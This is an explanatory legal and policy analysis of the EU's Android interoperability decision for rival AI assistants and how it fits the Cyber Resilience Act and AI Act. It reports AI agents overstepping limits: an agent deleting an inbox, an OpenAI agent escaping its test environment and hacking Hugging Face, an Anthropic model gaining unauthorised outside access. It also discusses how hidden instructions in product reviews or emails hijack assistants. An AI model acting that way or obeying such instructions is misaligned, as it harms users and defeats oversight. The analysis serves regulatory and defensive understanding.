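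Apple proposed a design for this purpose in which a rival's assistant would send its request to a "trusted OS agent", AI software in the operating system that would carry out the task and protect the user from mistakes and attacks. The rival's assistant would not see the screen or the data. In the grocery order, the agent would read Tom's message and put the milk in the basket, and the rival would learn only that the order had gone through. This would protect Tom better than any consent screen. But the rival's assistant would never be better than the gatekeeper's agent, and the gatekeeper would see every request that its competitors' users make. The design would be more acceptable under Article 6(7) if Gemini also had to work through the agent and had no access of its own. Apple promises rivals only equal ways to start the assistant and equal space on the screen.

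### What companies told the Commission

The Commission gave Google the responses to its consultation but did not publish them, so the public knows only what respondents chose to release. The public record is lopsided because opponents were more outspoken.

Google's position has changed little since January, when its competition lawyer Clare Kelly told Android Authority (2026) that Android is "open by design" and that further rules, often driven by competitors' grievances, would compromise privacy, security and innovation. After the decision, Reuters journalist Foo quoted another Google lawyer, Kent Walker, as saying that the company had repeatedly offered solutions and that the Commission had discounted "extensive evidence of user harm". *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports Google's warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions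 bypasses safety guardrails in the hardware and risks a catastrophe. The certification scheme answers much of this objection because it covers the features that let an assistant operate other apps.

Google kept Android's Computer Control function for its own services. Android is open in other ways, because anyone can install a rival assistant and Google lets other companies build phones with Android. But that openness does not help a company that needs Computer Control.

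The measures do not bind Apple, but it has a large stake in the outcome. It fears that the Commission will later apply the same approach to the iPhone, which it says would be unlawful. It criticised the Commission for redesigning an operating system after less than three months' work, and for doing so without meaningfully involving the EDPB or the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The first criticism is exaggerated, since the Commission leaves the technical design to Google and met its engineers many times. The second is more serious, because the Commission cited its cooperation with privacy experts and the draft joint guidelines for the search data, but its announcement mentions neither for Android.

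Apple's strongest general complaint was that the draft left user consent as the only protection and prevented Google from vetting the companies that asked for access. The Commission largely accepted this point, though not necessarily because of Apple. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, also opposed the draft in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026).

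The concerns of Android phone makers are visible mainly in the assurances the European Commission gave them. Phone makers may still customise Android, choose which apps to install and set as defaults, and earn money from that, as long as they do not impede rivals' access. They need no new hardware, because a rival's wake word has to work only on phones that already have the necessary chip. Google must build the access itself and may not pass that work on to them. But a manufacturer that has heavily modified Android will still have to check that its changes don't break a rival's assistant.

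The final measures give rival assistant makers most of the features in the draft, but later and only with a certificate. This is a bigger risk for smaller developers than for large AI companies, which already have security teams that can document their processes. If the certification criteria are costly to meet, the decision could open Android mainly to a few very large companies.

### Google's challenge before the General Court

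Alphabet and Google Ireland challenged the decision in court on 28 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes. They ask the General Court to annul it in full or in part (Case T-639/26). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google is challenging both July decisions on the grounds that they harm privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users.

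Google will find it difficult to win with a general argument about security, because the Commission can point to the certification scheme, the power to suspend and the exception in Article 6(7). It probably has a better chance if it attacks particular measures, and Apple's response to the draft outlines how. Apple argues that Article 6(7) covers only features that the gatekeeper uses itself or makes available to its own services, and only for purposes that the gatekeeper also pursues. Google could raise this objection to the duty to let several wake words work at once, if it does not offer anything similar with its own services. The Commission can reply that if only one wake word worked at a time, users would have to give up "Hey Google" to use a rival's, so the rival's access would not be equally effective.

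Apple also objects that the Commission treats the same software both as a feature Google has to open and as a service that benefits from such features. This could matter for Gemini Nano, because the duty to share the model would lose its basis if the court saw it as one of Google's AI services instead of a part of Android. The Commission has prepared for this by limiting the measure to models that are part of the operating system, come with the phone and are already available to other developers.

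Google's argument about the privacy of people like Tom is weaker, even if the risk to them is real. Gemini can read the same screen and messages, so rival assistants would not introduce the harm Google describes. To win annulment on this ground, Google would have to show that giving more companies access creates a risk that neither certification nor the GDPR can control. The case was about two months old in early December 2026, and a judgment is unlikely before Google has to publish its certification terms and open the features.

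## Android's new access points and the Cyber Resilience Act

Google attacks the Android decision mainly on privacy and security grounds. Three months before the decision, EPICENTER went further, arguing in a briefing that the DMA and the CRA contradict each other, so Google cannot obey both on Android. If that is right, no certification scheme can solve the problem, and Google will have to break one of the two laws from December 2027.

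### The claim and its critics

Under Article 6(7) of the DMA, Google must give rival assistants access equivalent to Gemini's. According to the briefing, the CRA requires platforms to give other companies only the minimum access they need, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. If Google opened screen reading and the microphone to every qualifying company, it would create new points of attack. If it withheld that access, it could breach the DMA. The authors, both economists, call the two requirements "structurally irreconcilable".

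They illustrate the danger with CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. Its software had access to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The comparison is loose, because none of the eleven Android features gives a rival that kind of access. A bad update to a shopping assistant could order the wrong groceries or send a message to the wrong person, but it should not stop the phone from starting.

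In its response to the Commission's draft, Apple argued more precisely that the measures would force Google to breach three requirements in Annex I of the CRA: limiting attack surfaces, protecting data integrity, and data minimisation. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two senior members of Google's Android security team, report in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that the testing company DEKRA also sees a direct conflict over AI agents.

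The European Commission takes the opposite view. It says that the CRA continues to apply alongside the decision, which assumes that Google can obey both, but its explanation does not say how. Jose Ruiz, who directs cybersecurity at the testing company Applus+ Laboratories, also contradicts the claim, calling it "not only possible, but essential" to achieve both competition and cybersecurity. He signed Google's appeal for the Commission to consult security experts more closely, so he is not defending the decision. Google writes of a "direct tension" that the authorities must manage, but says that interoperability and security can coexist on Android. Several of the appeal's twelve signatories work for companies that test or certify products and would gain from strict certification, but even they do not go as far as EPICENTER.

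### What Annex I requires

The words "least privilege" do not appear in Annex I, which sets out the CRA's essential security requirements. The text published by the European Union begins with a general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Thirteen more specific requirements follow. They apply on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, and only where they are relevant to the product. Besides the rules on unauthorised access, attack surfaces and data minimisation, four matter most for an interface that lets one app operate others:

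- deliver the product with secure default settings;
- protect data, commands and programs against changes the user has not authorised;
- sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities;
- record relevant activity, such as access to data and functions, unless the user opts out.

The second part of Annex I requires manufacturers to test their products regularly after the sale, fix vulnerabilities without delay and distribute security updates free of charge.

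Together, the rules on access, data and attack surfaces come close to requiring least privilege, and technical standards may come closer. The European standards body ETSI is drafting a standard for operating systems, EN 304 626, which covers access control and the separation of programs in memory. The absence of the phrase "least privilege" is therefore not enough reason to dismiss the claim.

But even a strict duty of least privilege would not contradict the DMA. The principle limits access to what a task requires. An assistant ordering groceries needs to operate the supermarket's app during that task, but does not need to open the banking app. Article 6(7) entitles a rival to the access Gemini has for the same kind of task. If Gemini has more access than its tasks require, least privilege would oblige Google to reduce it, and the rival's entitlement would shrink too. The DMA requires equal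 access, which can be narrow, rather than the "maximum openness" EPICENTER describes.

### Screen automation, requirement by requirement

When a rival assistant uses screen automation for Ilse's grocery order, two companies have duties under the CRA. Google is the manufacturer of Android, and operating systems are on the CRA's list of important products, which face a stricter check before sale. The assistant is a separate product with its own manufacturer. The manufacturer's servers count as part of the product if the assistant cannot work without them and the manufacturer designed them or had them designed. If a start-up rents another company's AI model, the servers that run the model may fall outside the CRA.

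The CRA prescribes results and leaves the methods to manufacturers, so the table gives plausible ways of complying.

| Requirement | Google | The assistant's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | Check that the request comes from the assistant Ilse chose, and that she allowed screen automation | Secure accounts and servers so that nobody else can give the assistant orders |
| Attack surfaces | Provide one documented channel and close it when the task ends | Use only the functions the task needs |
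| Data minimisation | Show the assistant only the apps involved | Extract the shopping items and discard the rest |
| Secure defaults | Keep screen automation off until Ilse turns it on | Ask for confirmation before paying, unless she changes the setting |
| Integrity of commands | Keep the assistant out of security settings | Treat text on the screen as information and never as orders |
| Records | Show Ilse which assistant used which app | Keep a log she can check |

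Most of these measures are compatible with the DMA as long as Google also applies its own measures to Gemini. Google has already announced some of them. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* describes a notification that users cannot dismiss while Gemini is working in the background. Google also plans to show on Android's privacy dashboard which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Extending both features to rival assistants would serve the DMA and the Cyber Resilience Act.

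The attack surface is a harder case. EPICENTER is right that the risk grows once other companies can use Computer Control, because there will be more programs in which an attacker might find a flaw. But Annex I requires manufacturers to "limit" attack surfaces, and according to the CRA's preamble, products are expected to connect through programming interfaces, which manufacturers should secure.

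Android also has an older channel that criminals already abuse. Apple cites SharkBot, malware that used an accessibility function to read other apps, intercept security codes and start bank transfers. A purpose-built channel that checks the caller's identity could be safer, but only if Google also restricts the older one, because attackers could otherwise use both.

Data minimisation under the CRA depends on the product's intended purpose. Google cannot narrow that purpose to keep rivals out, because the DMA obliges it to offer them access. The developer of a rival assistant has an incentive to describe it as a helper for everything and then collect everything. Applying the minimisation test to each task prevents this, because an assistant that is ordering milk doesn't need last month's photos, even if it is advertised as a general helper.

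Google also points to a duty to ensure that third-party components do not compromise a product. This duty covers components that a manufacturer builds into its product, so it would probably apply to a phone maker that preinstalls a rival assistant. An assistant that Ilse downloads herself is a separate product, and its developer is responsible for it.

### The switch that bypasses certification

According to Kleidermacher and Liderman, the final measures require Google to let users bypass certification and grant screen automation to any app. The two laws come closest to contradicting each other over this requirement, which the Commission's explanation does not mention. Kleidermacher and Liderman say such loopholes help scammers, who persuade people to hand over access to their phones.

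The CRA does not forbid such a switch. It requires secure default settings, and Annex I lets users turn off automatic security updates. A bypass that stays off until the user finds it and turns it on is therefore secure by default. But manufacturers also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a scammer who calls the user, claims to be from their bank, and tells them how to turn on the bypass.

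Google could respond by blocking the switch during phone calls or imposing a one-day wait. But the Commission's decision rules out "additional user friction", and Gemini's users would face no such wait. Google would have to show that the delay is strictly necessary to protect the integrity of the system. It would have a good argument for a single wait, which delays a genuine user by one day and removes the urgency that scammers rely on. Repeated warnings would be harder to defend because people learn to tap through them.

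Article 6(7) and the CRA would contradict each other only if Google could make a feature safe enough for Gemini but not for any rival, whatever conditions the rival accepted. If the feature were too dangerous for everyone, the CRA would oblige Google to remove it from Gemini, and rivals would then have nothing to claim under Article 6(7). If some rivals are careful enough, they can be admitted through certification. The remaining possibility is that only Google can be careful enough, but the Commission refused to accept that claim from Apple without proof.

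### How often AI systems obey hidden instructions

A risk assessment needs evidence on how likely an attack is to succeed. The main new danger is indirect prompt injection. Apple cites a March 2026 study by Dziemian and colleagues from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University. They used a large public competition to test 13 leading models with instructions hidden in ordinary emails, documents and code, and found all 13 susceptible.

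This is strong evidence that the weakness is general, particularly because some of the researchers work for companies that sell such models, but it is weaker evidence about phones. An assistant that operates a shopping app reads product descriptions, reviews and adverts, any of which a stranger may have written. A model counts as susceptible if some attacks succeed, which does not show how often a typical attack succeeds.

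Apple also cites a November 2025 study by Lupinacci and colleagues, in which 17 of 18 models (94.4%) were vulnerable to direct prompt injection. That figure is less relevant than it looks, because in a direct attack the attacker addresses the model as a user would, whereas the danger to Ilse comes from text that her assistant happens to read.

Even a low success rate for hidden instructions matters when an assistant reads a lot. If it obeys one in 200 on average and meets 100 of them, the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, assuming the attempts are independent. Better models would reduce this figure, but perhaps never to zero. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in December 2025 that "there's a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated".

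That creates a problem under Annex I even without the DMA, because manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and every assistant that reads strangers' text has a known weakness. But the CRA defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an attacker could effectively use under practical conditions. This leaves room to assess the product as a whole, so an assistant could comply if other safeguards stop a hijacked model from doing serious harm. If the weakness alone were enough to break the rule, nobody could sell such an assistant in the EU, and Google would have to withdraw Gemini's version too.

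Those safeguards should not depend on the model's judgment. In February 2026, as Apple recounts, an AI agent called OpenClaw lost its instructions to wait for confirmation and deleted the email inbox of a director at Meta. No attacker was involved. If the operating system held back every payment or deletion until the user confirmed it, neither a lost instruction nor a hidden one could remove that step. Google could apply this requirement to Gemini and its rivals alike, which would serve both laws.

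### Four months without the main duties

The CRA's timetable does not match the Android decision's.

| Date | CRA | Android decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products apply | |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties apply | |
| 1 February 2027 | | Draft certification terms |
| 1 May 2027 | | Final terms; applications open |
| 1 August 2027 | | Deadline for opening the features |
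| 11 December 2027 | Main requirements apply | |
| 1 August 2028 | | Deadline for several wake words at once |

The reporting duties already cover products sold before they took effect. They apply to vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and, as TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026) notes, to severe security incidents. A manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to supply more detail. Once a fix is available, it has two weeks to file its final report. If criminals begin to hijack a rival assistant in August 2027, its developer will have to report this, and so will Google if the flaw is in Android. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, so a start-up could be late to report an attack on its assistant.

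The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. The Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has reached reasonable certainty. The EU's reporting platform does not yet record when this happens for exploited vulnerabilities, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide. Companies therefore have to keep their own evidence of when they became aware.

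For the 132 days between 1 August and 11 December 2027, rivals can use the new access points but no authority can enforce Annex I against Google or the developers. During this time, the GDPR still requires companies to secure personal data, and EU rules on radio equipment still require phones to protect networks and privacy and guard users against fraud.

The gap could last longer for products sold before 11 December 2027, which have to meet the main requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. A change that affects their compliance with Annex I counts as a substantial modification. Google is unlikely to benefit for long, though. EU product law applies to each unit separately, so phones first sold after that date must comply even if they run the same version of Android. The new wake-word functions due in Android 19 may well count as a substantial modification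 of older phones.

The greater danger for rivals is that the conditions change just after they have met them. Until December 2027, Google cannot cite Annex I as a binding duty to justify a restriction, and has to rely on the integrity exception and the certification scheme. After that it can, and might tighten access on that ground. A developer could redesign its assistant for August and have to redesign it again for December. Google could avoid this by writing the certification terms due in May with Annex I in mind.

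By 27 July 2026 the EU had not formally recognised any technical standard for the CRA, so no manufacturer could yet rely on one to show that its product complies. On that day the Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding, although the authorities are likely to follow it. TechInformed's list of the subjects covered includes open-source software, updates and reporting, but not the DMA. The CRA's preamble asks for guidance on how the law fits with other EU laws, so it would be good for the next edition to cover access that the DMA requires.

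### A CRA certificate or Google's own

EPICENTER proposes linking deep access to Android with the Cyber Resilience Act. Its proposal would require an independent audit for access to the microphone, screen contents, AI chips, voice triggers and sensors. Search data would go only to companies with documented privacy safeguards. The briefing compares this to EU payments law, which opened bank accounts to other companies under graduated conditions.

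The audit has an advantage over criteria that Google writes itself, because a legislature and independent standards bodies would set the test and outsiders could verify the result. That would fit the Commission's position in the Apple case better than criteria about a developer's reputation. Standards bodies could also update the test as AI changes, without a new decision under the DMA.

The certificate does not exist in the form assumed in the briefing. The CRA lets manufacturers of most products assess their own compliance and reserves stricter procedures for listed products, such as operating systems, browsers and password managers. The list includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants", which might cover a phone assistant that also controls lights and locks, but it does not mention phone assistants as such. Requiring an independent audit would therefore add a condition that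 the CRA does not impose on many rivals.

Some assistants could not get a certificate. The CRA does not cover open-source software that its makers supply without a commercial purpose, so a volunteer project would have no assessment to show Google. A strict version of the proposal would exclude such a project from the features it needs most.

Timing is another weakness. A developer might arrange an assessment before December 2027, but without recognised standards the assessor would have no agreed criteria to apply. Waiting for the CRA would keep the features exclusive to Gemini for longer.

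Annex I is also very general and has no test for hidden instructions. Even ETSI's December 2025 standard on AI security does not yet address the specific risks of agents, according to Kleidermacher and Liderman. Certification under the adopted scheme does cover whether an assistant can withstand hidden instructions. But the Commission left the live microphone and camera stream outside certification, while EPICENTER would require an audit for it. EPICENTER's briefing is more convincing here, because a dishonest app can do a great deal of harm by listening.

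Google wants more control than the measures give it. Kleidermacher and Liderman object that outside certifiers could admit an assistant without any oversight by Google or the phone makers, and they want the final say over approval, suspension and withdrawal. According to Wolters Kluwer, however, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke any certificate. If that is right, Google already has most of the control it is asking for.

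Once the CRA's main requirements apply, Google could accept proof of CRA compliance for ordinary security, such as encryption and updates, and limit its own review to resistance to hijacking. Developers would not have to prove the same thing twice, and Google would have fewer grounds for rejecting competitors.

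## Rival assistants on Android and the AI Act

Whether an assistant resists hijacking depends partly on its AI model, and the EU regulates AI under a separate law, the AI Act. EPICENTER claims the CRA gives Google a legal reason to keep rivals out, but the AI Act gives it almost none. The Act is much more likely to complicate the Android decision because an authority applying it and Google's certifiers could reach different verdicts on the same assistant, since the Act and the certificate cover different risks.

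### The roles in one grocery order

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and one company can have several roles. The table applies them to Ilse's grocery order.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The company that trained the model behind the assistant | Documentation for assistant makers; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity if the model has systemic risk |
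| Provider of the assistant | The company that offers it under its own name | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine; marking generated content; the high-risk rules for sensitive uses |
| Deployer | Nobody, because Ilse's use is private; a shop that used the assistant for work would be one | Few, unless the use is high-risk |
| Maker of Android | Google | None that concern rivals' access |
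| Provider of the on-device model | Google, if the assistant calls Gemini Nano | Documentation for the rival |

The transparency duty can also protect people other than the phone's owner. If the assistant writes to Tom from Ilse's account to ask which milk he wants, Tom is dealing with a machine too, and Article 50 arguably requires the provider to make sure he knows. Providers must also mark generated text, images and sound so that software can detect them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market to comply.

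### What the makers of models owe

A start-up that rents a model depends on the provider for information about it. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider to explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for the start-up to meet its own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum information required, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the technical means of connecting it, and the type and origin of its training data.

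Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its servers against intruders.

A voluntary code of practice turns these duties into detailed commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories examine at least four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and, in normal circumstances, to answer assistant makers' requests for further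 information within 14 days. Providers may use the code to show how they comply, but signing it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as the Omnibus's preamble confirms.

These duties do little for Ilse directly. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction and forwards her messages harms her and Tom, but the Act defines systemic risk by large-scale effects. A flaw that let one attacker take over millions of assistants might qualify as a systemic risk.

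### When a phone assistant becomes high-risk

A shopping assistant is not a high-risk system, but it can become one if it is used to screen job applicants, which is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Suppose a shop manager asks it to pick the best five applications in the shop's inbox. If the developer never intended the assistant for recruitment, Article 25 makes the shop the provider of a high-risk system, with duties on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy that a small shop could hardly meet. The developer would have to help by providing information unless it had clearly ruled out such uses. Most developers will therefore rule them out in their terms, which many managers will not read.

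Google could also have a duty in this case. Whoever supplies tools or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs. This duty could cover Gemini Nano and perhaps Android's screen automation. The Omnibus made breaches of this rule subject to fines.

An assistant with live access to the microphone and camera is also high-risk under the AI Act if it uses that access to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices. The Act already bans such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Google cannot check for emotion inference through certification, because the scheme does not cover the live stream.

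The rules for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. A recruitment assistant launched in October 2027 could therefore be exempt at first, but assistants change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

Phone assistants would almost never qualify as high-risk by the Act's other route, which is through EU product safety law. That route covers AI that works as a safety component, and the Omnibus's preamble excludes systems that only assist users, automate tasks or add convenience.

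### Why Google cannot cite the Act against rivals

Google has duties over Android under the GDPR and the CRA, which it can at least cite when it restricts access. Under the AI Act, Google is responsible for the models and systems it offers under its own name. Android lets Ilse's assistant operate other apps, but this doesn't make Google the assistant's provider, and the Act doesn't require Google to vet the assistant.

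Article 24 of the AI Act comes closest to a duty to vet. It requires distributors to check that a high-risk system carries the CE mark and comes with the required documents. Whether an app store counts as a distributor is debatable. Even if it does, the check covers only paperwork for high-risk systems, so it could not justify refusing an ordinary assistant access to screen automation.

The DMA and the AI Act rarely contradict each other directly. The DMA requires Google to open Android features to a rival assistant, and the AI Act requires the rival's provider to use them responsibly, so both companies can comply.

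The DMA and the AI Act come closer to contradicting each other over Gemini Nano, because both give Google duties over the same model. If Gemini Nano counts as a general-purpose model, Article 53 of the AI Act obliges Google to document it for the rivals that use it. The DMA also requires Google to document the interface, so these duties are compatible. Google has until 2 August 2027 to make versions released before 2 August 2025 comply with the AI Act, one day after it must give rivals equal access to the model. Later versions have no grace period.

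The documentation must include any acceptable-use policy. Such a policy could give Google grounds it otherwise lacks to act against a company that misuses Gemini Nano. It would be much easier to defend under the DMA if it also bound Google's own apps than if it applied only to rivals.

The conflict would be greater if Google put a model with systemic risk on the phone and opened it to other developers. Article 55 of the AI Act would then require Google to limit dangerous uses, while the DMA would require it to give rivals access as good as Gemini's. Google could still comply with both by applying the same limits to everyone, unless a risk came only from certain outside users.

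According to Morrison Foerster, the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, covers chatbots, app stores and operating systems and requires child-safety testing. Adoption is not expected before 2028. If the final text made the maker of an operating system responsible for the chatbots that run on it, Google would have a legal argument for vetting them that the AI Act does not provide.

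### Two checks that can disagree

Google's certificate covers "key agentic risks". The AI Act leaves most of the same risks to the assistant's provider, and the authorities intervene after launch. For ordinary assistants, the Act requires no approval before launch. Android certification therefore adds a prior check that the legislature did not impose, and a competitor runs or supervises it.

An assistant can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose a start-up builds an assistant on a small model that obeys almost any instruction it reads. The model is far below the threshold for systemic risk, and ordering groceries is not a high-risk use, so the AI Act requires little beyond transparency. The assistant should still fail certification, because a stranger could take control of it by putting instructions in a product review. An assistant built on a very capable model might have the opposite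 result. It could earn a certificate by resisting hidden instructions and asking for confirmation before every payment, while the AI Office finds that the provider has not done enough to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks.

These results are compatible because the two checks cover different things. Problems arise when Google or an authority treats one result as evidence for the other. A company that has met Article 55 may reasonably ask why Google still doubts its model, and Google may answer that Article 55 does not cover the hijacking of a shopping assistant. Google would have a weaker answer if it rejected the company because its model might help to build weapons, since that risk is unrelated to the integrity of Android and is the AI Office's responsibility.

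Certification is harder for start-ups that rent a model, because it also assesses the model itself. Annex XII doesn't entitle them to the results of tests against hidden instructions, and the detailed safety reports under the code of practice go to the AI Office. The model's provider may have its own assistant on Android and not want to help. Google could avoid this problem by testing the finished assistant and not demanding documents that only the model's provider has.

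Google will usually decide before regulators do, because it has four weeks to assess an application. If a national authority suspects that an assistant supervised by the AI Office breaks the Act, the AI Office has up to four months just to say whether it will take action.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act against models and AI systems. For a general-purpose model, it can demand documents and test the model through its interface or source code. The Commission can then tell the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a provider that doesn't comply.

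The Omnibus gave the AI Office more powers over the assistants it supervises. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* lists these powers as applicable from the same date. The AI Office can inspect business premises, copy and seal records, order a company to explain its system, and make a company's commitments binding. Besides fines, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If an assistant breaks the rules, the AI Office can order the provider to fix it or take it off the market.

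The European Commission would have a small staff to exercise these strong powers. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), slides from the proposal stage, officials asked for 53 full-time posts for the new supervision of AI systems and said they could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. They estimated that member states would need 117 posts for the same work. Centralising the work may avoid duplication, but 53 people would have to supervise assistants from some of the world's largest companies.

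The AI Office has begun with model makers, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models in October 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests concern security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews reported that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. During testing that summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

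Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption is a serious obstacle if the models were unreleased. But Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that come from a model's "development" as well as its use, which gives the Commission a good argument that the Act applies if the model was already on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure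 to assess risks during internal research.

Both companies make assistants that could apply for Android certification in May 2027, possibly with an investigation pending. Google may consider a developer's reputation, but a pending investigation has not established a breach, and Google competes with both companies. Rejecting them only because of an investigation would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the criteria be objective. Google could ask how their assistants behave when they meet an obstacle, since a model that breaks out of a test environment might also ignore limits on a phone, but it would have to ask the same about Gemini.

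### A restricted model behind a certified assistant

Suppose Ilse's assistant is Pip, whose maker also trained the model behind it. Google certifies Pip in May 2027. A year later the AI Office tests the model and concludes that it gives attackers serious help in breaking into power grids. Events could then run as follows:

1. The Commission discusses the problem with Pip's maker, which can offer commitments. If they are good enough, the Commission makes them binding and Pip carries on.
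2. If they are not, the Commission tells the maker to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.
3. The measure binds Pip's maker. It does not bind Google, and Pip's certificate remains valid.
4. The maker switches Pip off in the EU or gives it another model. Since certification covers the underlying model, the replacement probably needs a new assessment, which can take four weeks.

Neither Google nor Pip's maker receives contradictory orders. The DMA gives the maker a right to use Android's features but doesn't require it to use them, and Google only has to keep them available. But while the Commission and the maker are still talking, Google has to give deep access to an assistant whose model the AI Office considers dangerous. Google probably can't suspend Pip, because that requires evidence of practices that can cause users immediate harm, and a model that helps people attack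 power grids is dangerous but doesn't harm Pip's users.

The outcome is worse if the maker has released the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Withdrawal stops the maker from distributing them but does not delete existing copies, so a start-up could keep running the model in its own certified assistant. Because the start-up did not train the model, the AI Office does not supervise that assistant, and a national authority would have to step in. Until it did, the start-up could keep its certificate and its access.

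If the Commission restricted the model behind Gemini instead, Google would have a commercial reason to close screen automation to everyone until Gemini returned. It could point out that Article 6(7) covers only features its own services can use. But the Android decision would still bind Google, which would have to ask the Commission to change it.

Google could settle most of these questions in the draft certification terms due on 1 February 2027. The terms could make a certificate lapse automatically when an authority restricts the assistant or its model, regardless of who trained the model, and state that an unfinished investigation does not affect the certificate. This would keep Google from judging risks that are the AI Office's responsibility and would close the gap for downloaded models.

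### One institution, two sets of files

The Commission enforces both laws here. Its Directorate-General for Competition and its Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) share the Android case, as the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (2026) shows. DG CONNECT also includes the AI Office, so it is involved with both laws.

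That makes informal coordination easy, but the law limits what the teams can share. Under the Omnibus's new Article 75a(8), the AI Office may use information collected with its powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. The DMA has a similar rule for information collected under it. If Google suspended a rival's assistant and the AI Office had evidence that the assistant was safe, the Office could not simply pass its file to the officials handling the rival's complaint under the DMA. The Office must publish its decisions finding that an AI system breaks the Act, and anyone can use those, but a confidential inspection that found nothing wrong would help the rival less.

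The duty to consult also has a gap, since the text does not mention the DMA team. Before restricting an assistant on a national market, the AI Office must notify that country's market surveillance authority and, where appropriate, consult other authorities that apply the AI Act. The Commission could close the gap with an internal rule, and should do so before the first certificates in May 2027.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the institution that ordered Google to admit rival assistants will also decide whether the biggest of them are safe enough. Officials might hesitate to restrict a company whose entry they had just secured. The Commission told member states that the AI Office does not have to meet the independence requirements for national market surveillance authorities. The risk is modest, because the Commission has little to gain from defending a dangerous assistant, but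 an independent authority would not face it.

The AI Office may not supervise every assistant from a company with its own model. The Omnibus leaves AI systems "related to products" covered by certain EU safety laws to national authorities, and one of those laws covers radio equipment, which includes phones. A company could argue that a preinstalled assistant such as Gemini falls under this exception. The argument seems weak because it would remove some of the most widely used assistants from the AI Office's supervision, and it is weaker still for an assistant that users download.

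### Is the DMA suited to AI agents?

Legislators wrote the DMA before ChatGPT existed, so some observers question whether it can deal with AI agents. Bostoen and Krämer (2025) gave an early answer in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, calling the DMA "surprisingly ready". They distinguished the danger that platforms shut agents out from the later danger that agents become gatekeepers and steer users towards favoured services. Their paper was published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

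The DMA already covers the phone's operating system, the most likely bottleneck where rivals could be shut out. To address steering, it has a category of "virtual assistants", defined broadly enough to include AI agents. Bostoen and Krämer still recommended several changes, including extending the sharing of search data to virtual assistants. The Commission has since done part of this without new legislation, by ruling that chatbots with a search function may receive Google's data.

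They also found a flaw in how the DMA counts business users. It counts developers who make their apps accessible through an assistant, but an agent using screen automation can operate an app whose developer has done nothing to make it accessible. An assistant could be essential to thousands of shops and still fall short of the 10,000 business users needed for its maker to be presumed a gatekeeper.

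The economist Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, is more concerned with timing. She accepts that competition between AI services is currently strong, but expects that Google could learn from its many users and pull ahead very quickly, so she prefers to keep the market open from the start. She argued that the Android measures would prevent a monopoly if the Commission adopted and enforced them as drafted. The Commission changed the draft, and rivals now need the certificate to use the features she considered essential. Her case for acting early still holds, but whether the measures would prevent a monopoly, as she expected, now depends on how Google runs the certificate scheme.

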